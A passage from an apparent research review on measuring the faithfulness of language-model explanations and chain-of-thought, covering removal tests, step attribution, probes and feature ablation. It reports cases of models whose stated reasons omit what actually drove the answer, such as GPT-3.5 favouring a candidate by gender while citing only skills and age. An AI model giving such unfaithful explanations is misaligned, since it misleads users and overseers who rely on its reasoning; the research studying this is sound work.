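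The omission rates for advisors may be too high, because each client has 15 unnamed factors and, with only three runs per score, one of them can easily come out ahead by chance. More reasoning seemed to improve the choice of which factors to name. As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort rose from none to high, the omission rate by sufficiency fell from 76 to 40 percent for advisors and from 25 to 3 percent for prompts. The order of the named factors didn't improve as steadily.

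Neither score tests a support set with several members. Suppose a model answers that the paid parcel can ship, citing the customer's payment and the item's presence in warehouse W. W gets a necessity score of zero because V also has the item. It probably gets a sufficiency score of zero too, because stock alone doesn't show that the customer has paid. W therefore looks irrelevant on both scores, even though payment and W together fix the answer. Pawar and colleagues compare sets of factors by averaging their members' scores. A direct test would hold all three cited factors fixed and vary the rest.

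### Removing what the model doesn't cite

Luo and colleagues come closer to treating the cited factors as a set. They call an explanation unsound if it cites something that had no influence and incomplete if it omits something that did. In an example they take from earlier work, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it switched to the other candidate, who was now the woman. Its explanations discussed skills and age but never gave gender as a reason.

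The method changes the answer to fit the explanation. A second model lists the facts in the question, checks which ones the explanation gives as reasons for the answer, and deletes the rest. The first model then gives a new answer to the shortened question. The deleted facts can't influence this answer, so the remaining facts determine it by construction.

The measure of success was the correlation between each fact's effect on the answer and how often the explanations credited it. On the questions where the hint had switched the answer, the method raised this correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48 and 0.57. The starting values were low partly because the test used only questions where the hint was known to work.

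The method can fail if the second model misidentifies the facts that the explanation cites as reasons for the answer, or if the first model gives a different explanation the second time and omits a fact that still affects its answer. It also can't show what the original answer depended on, because it replaces that answer.

Like the trace, the definition of completeness can miss facts that matter only in combination. It requires that no uncited fact has an effect, and the correlation tests facts one at a time. If an explanation of the paid parcel cites only payment, it looks complete, because changing either warehouse's stock alone has no effect. The method itself deletes both warehouses together, so it would expose the missing stock premise.

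A missing citation is also inconclusive. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving hint words out of written reasoning doesn't by itself prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. They recommend adding other tests, including ones that corrupt the reasoning.

### What removal can show about internal computation

The definitions of support refer only to inputs and answers, so a removal test can correctly identify which premises fix an answer without showing how the model computed it. Suppose a model calculates a speed in one step and uses it to calculate a travel time in the next. Once the time is in the text, the model can repeat it without the first step, even if it needed that step to write the second. Zhai and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what the model still needs after the reasoning has been written.

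Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, address part of this problem by measuring how each step affects later steps as well as the answer. They remove a step and record the change in the log probability of everything that follows. In the example, this would show that the time depends on the speed. They then fit a linear model that scores each step's influence on each later one. They distinguish this from two other kinds of causal question, one about the whole range of reasoning a model might have written and one about its internal representations, and they do not address the second.

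A sum of separate scores can't represent cases where either of two steps is enough. One version of the method also removes pairs of steps, which could reveal such cases, but it tries only as many random pairs as there are steps and input sentences. With 50 steps and sentences in total, it would test 50 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or about 4 percent.

Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems that a model usually got wrong without reasoning. They deleted steps that revealed the answer on their own and cut each solution off once it contained enough to reach the answer. They then searched for a small sufficient set within what remained, which avoids much of the redundancy that makes leave-one-out rates so low. They guided the deletions with a measure of influence computed inside the model, which reduced the text to between 18 and 31 percent of its steps. Deleting steps in random order did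 almost as well, leaving 22 to 33 percent.

Next they trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, to predict whether a step was important or removable. The probes were right at least 80 percent of the time, even though the activations all came from before the model wrote any later steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the same steps from the text and was right at most 60 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

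The probe results are good evidence that activations contain information about a step's later importance that is hard to read from the text, but they don't show that the model uses this information. The comparison with Gemini also gives the probes an advantage, because the labels came from a search guided by the model's internal signals and the probes had training examples. And if a problem has several small sufficient sets, a step labeled removable might belong to one of the others.

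Intervening on a model's internals gives stronger evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They identified the features active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after written reasoning. This overlap between two runs is unrelated to the intersection of minimal support sets. Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing the same number of random ones. Some of the features that mattered never appeared in the written reasoning. Removing the shared features as a group also avoids the problem of substitutes, though it doesn't show which of them were indispensable.

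In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters, so that the model can't easily supply it from memory. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues corrupt a step instead of deleting it and measure how far the model's confidence falls.

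Knowing which of these tests to trust is difficult because nobody can directly observe the reasoning they are supposed to measure. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports that a removal test ranked two models in the wrong order. Removing the written reasoning changed the answers less in the model that was more faithful by an outside criterion.

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, made a broader check possible by designing tasks in which the output shows which intermediate computations the model must have performed. They labeled 3,066 pieces of written reasoning from 10 models on 13 tasks and used them to test the leading measures of faithfulness. Most measures did little better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.70 for judging a whole piece of reasoning and 0.59 for judging a single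 step. Neither of the two best measures worked reliably across settings.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that such labels are tied to particular tasks, so the scores might differ for ordinary questions. Even so, the result of 0.59 for single steps is a strong reason for caution about inferring a model's internal reasoning from a list of indispensable steps.
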